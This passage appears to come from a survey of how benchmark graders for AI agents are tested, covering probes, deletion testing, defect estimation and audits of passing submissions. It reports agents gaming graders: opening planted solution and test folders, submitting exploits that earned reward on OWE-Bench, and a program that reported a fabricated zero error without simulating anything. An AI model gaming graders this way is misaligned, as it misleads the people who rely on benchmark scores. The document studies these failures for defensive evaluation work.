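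The split also depends on which probe is counted first. On the 24 tasks, the reference solution only reads the database, so a near-miss that skips a lookup leaves the same final state and also passes the comparison. Near-misses alone might have exposed nearly all 57 tasks, although someone would have to decide whether skipping a lookup makes the run wrong. The 58% therefore covers only what near-misses add after the no-op, and their share when used alone is probably higher.

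### How many near-misses a tester needs

On the 33 tasks, the grader rejects an average of 53% of the near-misses. Suppose a grader rejects exactly 53%, and the tester draws *m* near-misses at random, allowing repeats. The grader rejects all of them with probability 0.53^*m*, so the chance that at least one exposes the defect is

1 − 0.53^*m*

This gives 47% for one draw and 96% for five. But 53% is an average over tasks, and the formula gives too high a figure when tasks differ. Suppose half the graders reject 16% of near-misses and the other half reject 90%, which also averages 53%.

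| Near-misses drawn per task | Every grader rejects 53% | Half reject 16%, half reject 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 72% | 58% |
| 3 | 85% | 63% |
| 5 | 96% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 83% |

In the mixed case, the first draw exposes most of the lenient graders, and further draws on those tasks add little. The strict graders reject nine near-misses in ten, so many of them remain unexposed after five draws. Any mix of rejection rates is expected to leave at least as many graders unexposed as a uniform rate with the same average, because the average of *r*^*m* over different rejection rates *r* is never less than the average rate raised to the power *m*. Zhang and colleagues published only the average, so 96% is the most that five such draws per task could be expected to expose.

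On τ²-bench, a tester can run every near-miss, because each is a short list of actions that runs without a model. Sampling matters more when each run is slow, as on the incident tasks, where the grader measures live traffic for three minutes.

### Why the no-op found nothing on Terminal-Bench

The no-op failed on all 72 usable tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science. Corrupted outputs exposed defects on six of the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and three of the 39 TB-Science tasks. The no-op therefore exposed none of the nine known defective tasks in these two benchmarks, compared with 42% of those in τ²-bench.

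The difference comes mostly from the tasks. The correct outcome of an airline task can be to change nothing. A terminal task usually requires a file or program that the untouched container lacks, so even a weak test detects its absence. The share of defects a no-op finds on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the share it will find on another.

Earlier testing can also lower a probe's share. If developers run the no-op before release and repair every task it passes, a later audit will find no defects with it. That would be a sign that the probe was useful, and the developers would still need to rerun it after changing a grader.

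The nine tasks are a minimum because, as Zhang and colleagues note, their generic corruptions are a weaker test of a grader than corruptions written from its source code.

### Deleting checks from the grader

One way to know the total number of defects is to introduce them deliberately. The tester deletes one check from the grader and reruns the probes. If a probe that used to fail now passes, the probes can detect the loss of that check. Repeating this for each check gives the exact share of deletions that the probes detect.

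A probe detects the deletion of a check only if no other check rejects the probe. Suppose a grader has five checks and the no-op fails all of them. If the tester deletes any one check, the other four still reject the no-op, so the no-op detects none of the five deletions. Five near-misses, each failing only one check and each a different one, would detect all five. Near-misses are therefore worth writing even for a grader that rejects the no-op.

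Before they trusted a task's official verdicts, Zhang and colleagues checked, among other things, that the probes could detect the deletion of a test. The probes detected the deletion on every SWE-bench Verified task. But according to the published description, the researchers deleted only one test per task, so it is unclear whether the probes would detect the loss of any other test. They did not run this check on Terminal-Bench or TB-Science.

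*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) tests Hill's own program for checking evidence bundles. These are sets of files that let a stranger recompute a project's published results. The program had 112 statements that could reject a bundle. Hill disabled them one at a time, running the whole test suite and 16 tampered bundles each time. Neither the tests nor the bundles detected the loss of 75 of the statements. The 16 bundles were made to prove that the program could reject bad evidence, but on their own they detected only ten of the losses.

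Adding tests for defects that people had already found did little to improve coverage. Hill repaired four such defects, which raised the number of covered statements from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. Both newly covered statements came with the repairs, and none of the 75 previously uncovered ones gained a test. Writing tests specifically for the uncovered statements raised coverage to 112 of 119, and later to all 146 in a larger version.

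An outside engineer then found another false accept in the version with the perfect score. The program didn't check that a bundle contained its own evidence, so it passed one whose evidence was stored elsewhere. Deletion testing only removes checks that exist, so it can't count the requirements that a grader's author forgot. The no-op passes on τ²-bench came from the same kind of omission.

Hill's study covers one program, and its author made all the measurements, so two thirds can't be taken as a typical share of untested checks. Hill also reports seven occasions when a measuring tool signalled success without measuring anything, including one that produced a perfect score. A tester should confirm that a tool can report a low score before believing a high one.

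### Planting known weaknesses

A tester can also plant defects and count how many an audit finds. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) did this with 12 small programming tasks that came with formal proofs. Each task had a sound version and one with a planted defect, such as a proof that established less than the task required. The proof checker accepted all 24 versions. The audit found 10 of the 12 defects on its first attempt and all 12 after retries, and it flagged none of the sound versions.

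The total number of planted defects is known exactly, but the sample is small. The audit found 10 of 12, which gives a 95% interval of 55% to 95% for the share of such defects it would find. The researchers also chose tasks that were easy to inspect, and real defects may be harder to find than planted ones.

Planting defects only tests for weaknesses that somebody has thought of. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) first tried to have autonomous agents deceive its checking system, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop. It then used a fixed catalogue of planted defects, and it lists as a limitation that this method can't find attacks nobody has named.

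*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants a known flaw in each of its 89 tasks: a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. With the ordinary task prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened those files on 30 of 87 completed tasks (34%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 48%. A general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 16% but raised Gemini's to 60%.

These percentages show that ordinary runs are a poor way to look for leaks. On about two thirds of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's run gave no sign of the planted leak. The percentages don't measure how well an audit finds shortcuts, because an agent may notice the folder and leave it alone. To measure that, a tester could give an auditing method the same 89 environments and count how many of the planted leaks it reports.

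### Estimating the total from overlap

Software engineers have long estimated the number of undiscovered defects in a document or program with a method from wildlife counting, called capture-recapture. Two reviewers inspect the same material separately. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) calls the number of defects each finds *A* and *B*, and the number both find *C*. If the second reviewer is equally likely to find any defect, the share of the first reviewer's defects that the second also finds, *C*/*A*, should be close to the second reviewer's share of all *N* defects, *B*/*N*. This gives

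*N* ≈ *A* × *B* / *C*

For example, if one reviewer finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 defects are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain unfound.

The formula can give an implausibly high estimate, as it does for *Probe to Generate* and UTBoost. Their tests rejected 329 and 129 SWE-bench patches respectively, with only 14 in common, which gives an estimate of about 3,030 wrong patches. The ten agents had roughly 3,800 passing patches in total, so about 80% of their passes would be wrong. No audit of SWE-bench Verified has found a share close to that.

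The formula fails here because the two methods look for different defects, which makes the overlap small and the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if both methods found the same easy defects, because the overlap would then be large. False alarms also distort the estimate, since a correct patch that one method wrongly rejects adds to *A* or *B* but rarely to *C*. Someone therefore has to check which findings are real defects before using the formula.

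More elaborate versions relax the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts these versions into four types by whether some bugs are easier to find than others and whether some testers are better. In its worked example, six batches of bug reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch. The estimated total is 24, so the testers have found half. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a usable estimate.

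For graders, this would mean at least four separate audits of the same tasks. The auditors would also have to publish which defects each audit found, not just how many, because, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the method needs separate counts for defects that only one inspector found and defects that both found.

### What a run of rejections supports

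For a grader that has rejected every wrong submission, there is a simpler upper bound than the Wilson formula. If the true false accept rate is *p*, the grader rejects *n* independent submissions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 100 rejections without a false accept, the 95% upper bound is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. The Wilson bound is somewhat higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval.

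Either bound applies only to submissions drawn the same way as the test set. All 72 no-ops on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science failed, so the 95% upper bound on the share of similar tasks that would pass a no-op is about 4%. But 9 of the same 72 tasks (12.5%) accepted a corrupted output, a different kind of wrong submission that this bound doesn't cover.

The submissions also have to be independent. Three hundred mutants of one reference solution may all fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than one mutant. Rerunning the same probe against a deterministic grader adds no evidence.

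Training breaks the condition more seriously. Suppose one wrong submission in 10,000 contains a pattern that the grader wrongly passes. A tester who draws 300 wrong submissions has only a 3% chance of seeing the pattern and will usually report a bound of 1%, which is correct. Now suppose a model in training produces wrong submissions of the same kind, 256 per step for 300 steps. About eight of these 76,800 submissions would contain the pattern even if the model learned nothing. But the grader rewards the pattern each time it appears, so it becomes more common. By the end, the grader could pass far more than 1% of the model's wrong submissions, although the grader itself has not changed. A tester would have to sample again from the trained model to get a new bound.

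### What TestJack found in passing submissions

Re-examining real submissions that passed can also show what probing missed. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 4,487 passing submissions from recent models on five coding benchmarks. For each submission, a coding agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for those the submission seems to violate. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. If the submission fails, a second agent decides whether the task description requires the tested behaviour. TestJack refuted 1,545 submissions, or 34.4%.

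This is the share of passes that were undeserved, not the false accept rate. The last column below estimates the false accept rate as the number of refuted submissions divided by the number refuted or failed, assuming every failure was deserved.

| Benchmark | Submissions that passed | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Estimated false accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 of 1,000 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
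| SkillsBench | 55 of 85 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 of 1,462 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 of 6,236 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 of 79 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of refuted passes varies sevenfold across the benchmarks, while the estimated false accept rate hardly varies. The benchmarks seem to differ mainly in how often agents succeed. On a hard benchmark, most submissions are wrong, so even a fairly strict grader passes many wrong submissions for each correct one it passes. The 43.5% on DeepSWE is therefore weak evidence that its hand-written tests are worse than those of SWE-bench Verified.

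Many of the refuted submissions resemble known probes. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a music server should store the paths of album images in a new database column. The agent wrote the code that uses the column but never created the column, and its submission passed because the only graded test checks whether a scan finds an image file. Removing the code that creates the column from the reference patch would have produced much the same submission. In another task, the code should count the records it couldn't move. The agent's code always reports one failure, and it passed because the official test has exactly one conflict.

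Other errors are hard to predict without seeing the agent's work. In one DeepSWE task, which is to build a store for web cookies, 42 submissions passed the official tests. Tests written from the task description alone showed that 11 of them were wrong. Yao and colleagues then audited three of the remaining 31 in detail. The audits led to four more tests, which showed that another 13 were wrong. One of these tests catches code that sends a protected cookie over a secure WebSocket connection, although under the task's rules such cookies may be sent only over HTTPS.

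Across DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, tests that TestJack wrote before seeing any submission recovered 13.4% of the full audit's refutations. Auditing up to three submissions per task and sharing the resulting tests raised this to 72.4%. SWE-ABS, which builds its tests from mutants of the reference patch, recovered 9.9%.

These percentages are accurate only if the full audit is correct, which is doubtful. The cheaper version of TestJack refuted 1,822 DeepSWE submissions and the full audit refuted 1,240, but only about 900 were on both lists. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions, which they found in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. The full audit refuted 50% of the submissions that SWE-ABS rejected, but it also refuted 43% of all passing submissions, so SWE-ABS's rejections matched the audit only slightly better than a random selection would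 have. Until people adjudicate a sample from each method, the 34.4% figure suggests a large problem whose exact size is uncertain.

### What OWE-Bench found in 2,912 runs

*OWE-Bench* is a set of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) report how it was probed before release and a later review of every leaderboard run. Before release, they checked that missing and invalid submissions got the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution got its expected baseline. Red-team agents then tried to raise their scores without doing the work, sometimes with access to the grader's source code. The grader runs separately from the agent, on inputs the agent never sees.

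Afterwards, language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked each exploit the models reported. They counted 38 deliberate attempts, or 1.3% of runs, and eight of these earned some reward. Six of the eight came from a task to reconstruct machine parts from drawings, where the agents' programs returned copies of public example parts. The designers had set the task's baseline at the score of such a copy, so three of the six earned nothing above it. The other two rewarded attempts kept working memory outside the permitted area. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

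The pre-release work therefore seems to have left few openings that agents used. But the hand check covered only what the models had reported, so any exploit the models missed would not have been counted. Cole and colleagues say that finding no attempts does not prove there were none. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had no counted attempt in 208 runs, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the attempt rate. That bound is optimistic, because each model ran every task eight times and attempts cluster by task. Seven of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 attempts were on the same task.

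The OWE-Bench figure can't be compared with TestJack's 34.4%, because a benchmark can have very little cheating and still pass a lot of wrong work. Cole and colleagues counted deliberate exploits, while most of the work that TestJack refutes could be honest but incomplete.

### Cost and yield compared

The costs below include model calls but not the time people spent on adjudication. The rows use different tasks and units, so they can't be used to rank the probes.

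| Probe | Cost | Defects exposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | One grading run per task, no model | 24 of 57 known weak tasks on τ²-bench, 0 of 9 on the two terminal benchmarks | Zhang and colleagues |
| Fixed content-free replies | One judge call per reply and question | False accepts in all seven judges listed earlier, at worst on 2.9% to 95.1% of questions | Zhao and colleagues |
| Near-misses of action lists | One grading run each, no model | The other 33 of the 57 weak tasks on τ²-bench | Zhang and colleagues |
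| Corrupted outputs and shortened scripts | One grading run each, no model | 9 of 72 terminal tasks | Zhang and colleagues |
| Reference patch with one hunk removed | One grading run per hunk, no model | Up to 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks | Zhang and colleagues |
| Answers written from the grader's code | A model reads every grader | 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam | Zhang and colleagues |
| Red-team agent | About 3 cents per task with Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Rajan |
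| Full audit of passing submissions | About $9 per submission | 1,545 of 4,487 submissions refuted | Yao and colleagues |
| Audit of a sample, with shared tests | About $1.40 per passing submission | 72% of the full audit's refutations on three benchmarks | Yao and colleagues |
| Review of every run for exploits | Not reported | 38 attempts in 2,912 runs, 8 of them rewarded | Cole and colleagues |

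## Defects that wrong submissions cannot reveal

A grader that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test with only wrong submissions. Such a test can also mislead when the reference solution is wrong, when the grader's verdict changes from run to run, or when the evidence the grader reads is false or incomplete. Each of these problems needs a different kind of test.

### Correct work that the grader rejects

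Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, show how far the two error rates can diverge. They had language models write tests for HumanEval's 164 programming problems from the descriptions alone, then ran the tests on 2,464 programs. A much larger set of existing tests had classified 1,560 of these programs as correct and 904 as wrong. The tests written by four sizes of the model Qwen2.5 rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs but passed only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. A tester who used only the wrong programs would have missed that these graders reject most correct programs.

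Testing graders on one correct program is enough to catch most of those that reject correct work. Only 20% to 39% of the Qwen graders accepted the reference solution, and those that did had a false reject rate of about 5% or less on other correct programs. The 5% is somewhat optimistic because Qwen models also wrote those programs. For one set of graders, the rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4% on correct programs from outside the Qwen family.

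A correct variant can reveal more grader defects the more it differs from the reference. The correct variants that Zhang and colleagues made for τ²-bench show only that the grader tolerates harmless extra steps, but an agent may solve a task by a completely different route. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found eight solutions on OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks, that took a valid alternative route but that the grader marked as failures.

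*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a false reject that neither a harmless addition nor renaming variables in the reference would have exposed. A bug report says that a program's help text leaves out one option. A model judge added the option and reported that it then appeared on screen, but the patch scored zero. The test requires the help function to return the text, as the reference does, while the patched function still prints it.

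### Two checks from the software-revival study

Liu and colleagues logged 28 grader defects in their benchmark, ReviveBench, which asks agents to revive old scientific software or build engineering programs, such as a circuit simulator, from a specification. Most of the defects were false rejects, even though the team routinely ran the reference solution through its graders. A false reject looks just like an agent's failure, which helps explain why the team first blamed the model.

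In one of their remedies, the achievability probe, the tester solves every case by the method the specification prescribes and records the error. Suppose the specification prescribes a method accurate to 1%, the reference uses a more accurate one, and the grader allows an error of 0.5%. The reference passes, but an agent that follows the instructions fails. On its first use, the probe found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet. The team also deleted one case because they couldn't show that its threshold was reachable.

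The other remedy is to compare runs the team already has. If several independent submissions fail in the same way, the tester investigates the task before blaming the agents. In one task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference. The reference had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined.

Agreement between submissions is a reason to investigate the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another ReviveBench case, four submissions agreed on a number that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The code that generated the case repaired a self-crossing polygon before measuring its area, while the grading code measured the polygon unrepaired. Models can also misread a problem in the same way, as they did on the contest problems.

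### A reference that agrees with itself

A reference solution that generates the expected answers will match them even if it is based on a misreading of the task. This happened in a ReviveBench task about software that works in repeated cycles, called scans. The reference followed the wrong convention for a delay, so its log showed events one scan late. Liu and colleagues discovered this only when three models produced identical logs that showed the events one scan earlier. The specification's worked example contradicted the reference.

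Probes made from the reference could not have exposed the error. Similarly, when one model writes the solution, the grader and the probes, the probes can't expose that model's misreading.

Liu and colleagues recommend storing a self-test alongside the grader, with answers worked out by hand from the specification. The person who writes it must not copy values from the reference's output. In this case, comparing the reference with the worked example would have been enough.

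### Verdicts that change on the same input

A tester who runs each wrong submission once will count every rejection as correct, even if the grader would pass the same submission on the next run. Zhang and colleagues ran the MCP-Atlas judge at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, and its verdict still changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

This is a minimum for the number of unstable tasks. If the judge passes an answer with probability *p* on each run, independently, then the chance that *n* runs do not all agree is

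1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an answer passes 90% of the time, two runs disagree only 18% of the time. The chance of seeing both verdicts rises to 27% with three runs and 65% with ten, and reaching 95% takes 29 runs. A check that requires three matching verdicts, such as the one Zhang and colleagues applied to SWE-bench Verified, therefore catches most verdicts that are close to a coin toss but misses most occasional errors.

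Instability also makes the judge's other results harder to interpret. Wording may not explain all 47 rejections of correct paraphrases, because the judge also failed to give full marks on 25 tasks when Zhang and colleagues submitted the reference claims word for word. If those 25 are among the 47, the new wording explains only 22 of the rejections. To separate the effect of wording from that of instability, a tester would have to run both versions several times on each task.

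The judge also rejected numbers within its stated tolerance on 100 tasks and accepted numbers outside that tolerance on 40. A tester who submitted only wrong numbers would have found only the smaller problem and probably concluded that the judge was too lenient.

Ordinary tests can be unstable too. *AuraForge* (2026) builds security tests for training coding agents, some of which fail a patch if the program takes too long or uses too much memory. These thresholds sometimes fail even the developers' original fix, and they account for nine of the 18 false rejects from the project's generated tests. The suggested repair is to test whether the program refuses the harmful input, or to set the limit on the amount of work it does, which doesn't depend on how busy the machine is.

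### Tools that report what did not happen

Most graders are written on the assumption that the tools in the environment work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this assumption in four benchmarks.

Their clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which agents look up and update simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the environment checks the request's format and replies that the request was accepted and executed, but no code performs the update. The grader then searches the conversation for that reply and checks the request's content. Of the 150 tasks that need an update, the grader checks 60 from the conversation alone. For the other 90, it also looks at some stored data, but it never reads back the record that should have changed.

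The benchmark's designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but it appears in neither the instructions nor the tool descriptions given to the agent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore count the false message as the defect, not the missing update. The published success rates on these tasks, which reach 71.33%, measure whether the agent sent the right request. That may be reasonable to measure, but a careful agent that looks up the record afterwards will find its update missing and may waste time trying to fix it.

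Wrong submissions can't expose this defect. The grader appears to work because it fails both an agent that does nothing and one that requests the wrong dose. To find the defect, a tester has to call the tool and then check the record without relying on the tool's reply.

Bellibatlu and colleagues turned this into a general method. For each tool, they write down what it should do according to its description, including when it should refuse. A program then saves the environment's state before and after calling the tool and checks whether the change matches what they wrote. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, a tool that adds mobile data should refuse if the phone line isn't active, but someone had disabled that check in the code. When the program called it on a suspended line, the tool added 40 GB and billed the customer $80.

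None of the reference solutions uses the tool on an inactive line, so replaying them did not reveal the fault. The researchers altered the reference solutions of all 1,120 tasks that use the tool so that the agent suspends the line, adds the data and then reactivates the line. The grader gave every altered solution full marks. After the researchers repaired the tool, it rejected the request to add data, so the data was missing and the grader failed all 1,120 runs. The test shows that the grader can give full marks to runs that rely on the fault, but it does not measure how often real agents trigger the fault.

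The checking program detected only 11 of the 51 faults that the researchers planted in real tools. In 29 of the 33 clear misses, the written promise covered the fault, but no call revealed a difference in behaviour. Reading the code by hand had found seven of the study's eight main defects, so reading worked better for finding problems in this study, and execution was mainly useful for confirming them.

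A submission can also supply false evidence about itself. In a fluid-simulation task, Liu and colleagues asked agents to report the mass-conservation error of their simulated flow, and the grader used the reported number without checking it. One 134-line program evaluated formulas printed in the specification instead of running a simulation, and it always reported zero error. It passed every check after the team renamed one field in its output.

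The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the grader didn't require one, so the team withdrew an earlier claim about what the scores showed. In a circuit-layout task, the team had avoided this problem by recomputing the wire length from the submitted layout and comparing it with the reported length.

### Requirements that leave no evidence

A run that meets a requirement can leave the same evidence as a run that breaks it. A deterministic grader must then be wrong about one of them. One example is the Terminal-Bench task of destroying a file by overwriting it.

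A tester can detect this defect without running the grader, by comparing everything the grader would receive from a run that meets the requirement and from one that doesn't. If there is no difference, rewriting the grader won't help. Either the environment has to record more or the designer has to drop the requirement.

How an agent reached its result can be just as hard to see. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) distinguishes whether an outcome occurred from whether the information the agent gathered supported it. An agent that compares prices and one that guesses can both book the cheapest hotel, and the bookings database would look the same in both cases.

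When evidence is missing, an agent writing a grader may check something else instead, such as whether the agent being graded used a certain phrase. Veritas's instructions forbid this and tell the agent writing the grader to declare the requirement unchecked. An earlier version required it to state which evidence each check reads. Agents often recognised that a database can't show a promise made in conversation. But enforcing these statements did not improve the graders enough to meet Zhang and colleagues' standard, so they kept only a list of the available evidence at the top of the instructions.

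The reported score should also reflect any requirement that the grader didn't check. *AgentEval* (2026) uses three labels instead of two, and gives bounds where evidence is missing. If the evidence shows that 50 of 100 runs succeeded and 30 failed, but is inconclusive for the other 20, the success rate is between 50% and 70%. Counting those 20 as passes or as failures would give a single figure that the evidence doesn't support.

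Missing evidence also limits later audits. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two model judges reviewed recorded runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's, and roughly halved the number of false rejects each found.

### Specifications that no submission can meet

A grader can apply a specification perfectly and still reject every correct program, if the specification is impossible to satisfy. Failing to find a solution that passes is weak evidence of this, because the task may just be hard. In formal verification, one can sometimes prove that no solution exists.

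Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, ask agents to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a list of formal specifications. A proof checker called Lean grades the result. The benchmark has 43 software projects and 2,705 specifications. An agent that suspects a mistake can submit a proof of one of three things:

- the reference program breaks a specification;
- no program can meet a particular specification;
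- each specification in a group is possible, but no program can meet them all.

The last claim means that, for two specifications *S*₁ and *S*₂, some program satisfies *S*₁ and some program satisfies *S*₂, but no program satisfies both.

One such conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text in which the equals sign fills unused space at the end. One specification required a function to recognise the equals sign as padding, while another required it to reject every character in a range that includes the equals sign. Human reviewers had missed the contradiction, and an agent proved it in one line after expanding the definitions. Wrong submissions could not have revealed this defect, because they should fail anyway and the contradiction would have made correct programs fail too.

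During development, the audits found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 projects. People checked each finding against the original software, and Ye and colleagues repaired all 38 specifications before release. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which would leave about two undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because the two agents are likely to find the same defects easy to detect.

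The mechanism also can't show whether a specification requires the right thing. For example, a specification might require only that a sorting function return a list of the right length. The reference meets this specification, but so does a function that returns its input unchanged. Wrong submissions are the right test for this defect.

### How a stricter grader starts rejecting correct work

A tester who finds a false accept usually adds a check that rejects the wrong submission and accepts the reference. Many checks would do this, and some of them would also reject correct work. Suppose a wrong patch omits a warning, and the tester adds a check for the reference's exact warning text. The wrong patch now fails, but so does every correct patch that words the warning differently. Rerunning the wrong patch and the reference would not reveal this fault.

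Giving an agent more information can make the graders it writes worse. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent their list of available evidence and library of rules, but not their principles for writing graders. The agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. On τ²-bench, its agreement with the official verdicts (kappa) fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 it scored without any of the additions.

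The new SWE-bench tests from Yu and colleagues had this problem on 53 of 500 tasks (10.6%). The researchers call this a false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that it is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches those tests reject. Measuring that share would require a set of patches known to be correct.

*Scientific Agents* (2026) reports a small test of two sets of answer-checking rules on both wrong and correct answers. The original rules rejected only 16 of 32 wrong answers written to fool them, such as "label or other" where the answer is "label". Stricter rules rejected 31. Both versions passed 16 of 17 correct answers and failed the same one, because the checker reads only the first number it finds. The stricter rules also changed no score when the researchers applied them to real model responses.

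Loosening a grader needs the same care. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses a model to relax a requirement that the task description doesn't state, then regrades existing patches. It accepts the relaxed tests only if at least one still fails on the unrepaired code, the reference passes, and every patch that passed before still passes. Even if more patches then pass, that alone doesn't show the original test was too strict, because weaker tests tend to pass more patches. The paper therefore compares the results with those from relaxing other tests as a control.

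The practical safeguard is to keep collections of wrong submissions and correct variants, and to rerun both after every change to the grader. The hardening loop for terminal tasks did this with known honest solutions and a fresh attempt at the task. When adjudication shows that a grader rejected correct work, that submission should be added to the correct variants.

The size of the collection limits what the safeguard can show. If 16 randomly drawn correct answers all still pass after a change, the change could wrongly reject up to about 17% of such answers (the 95% upper bound).
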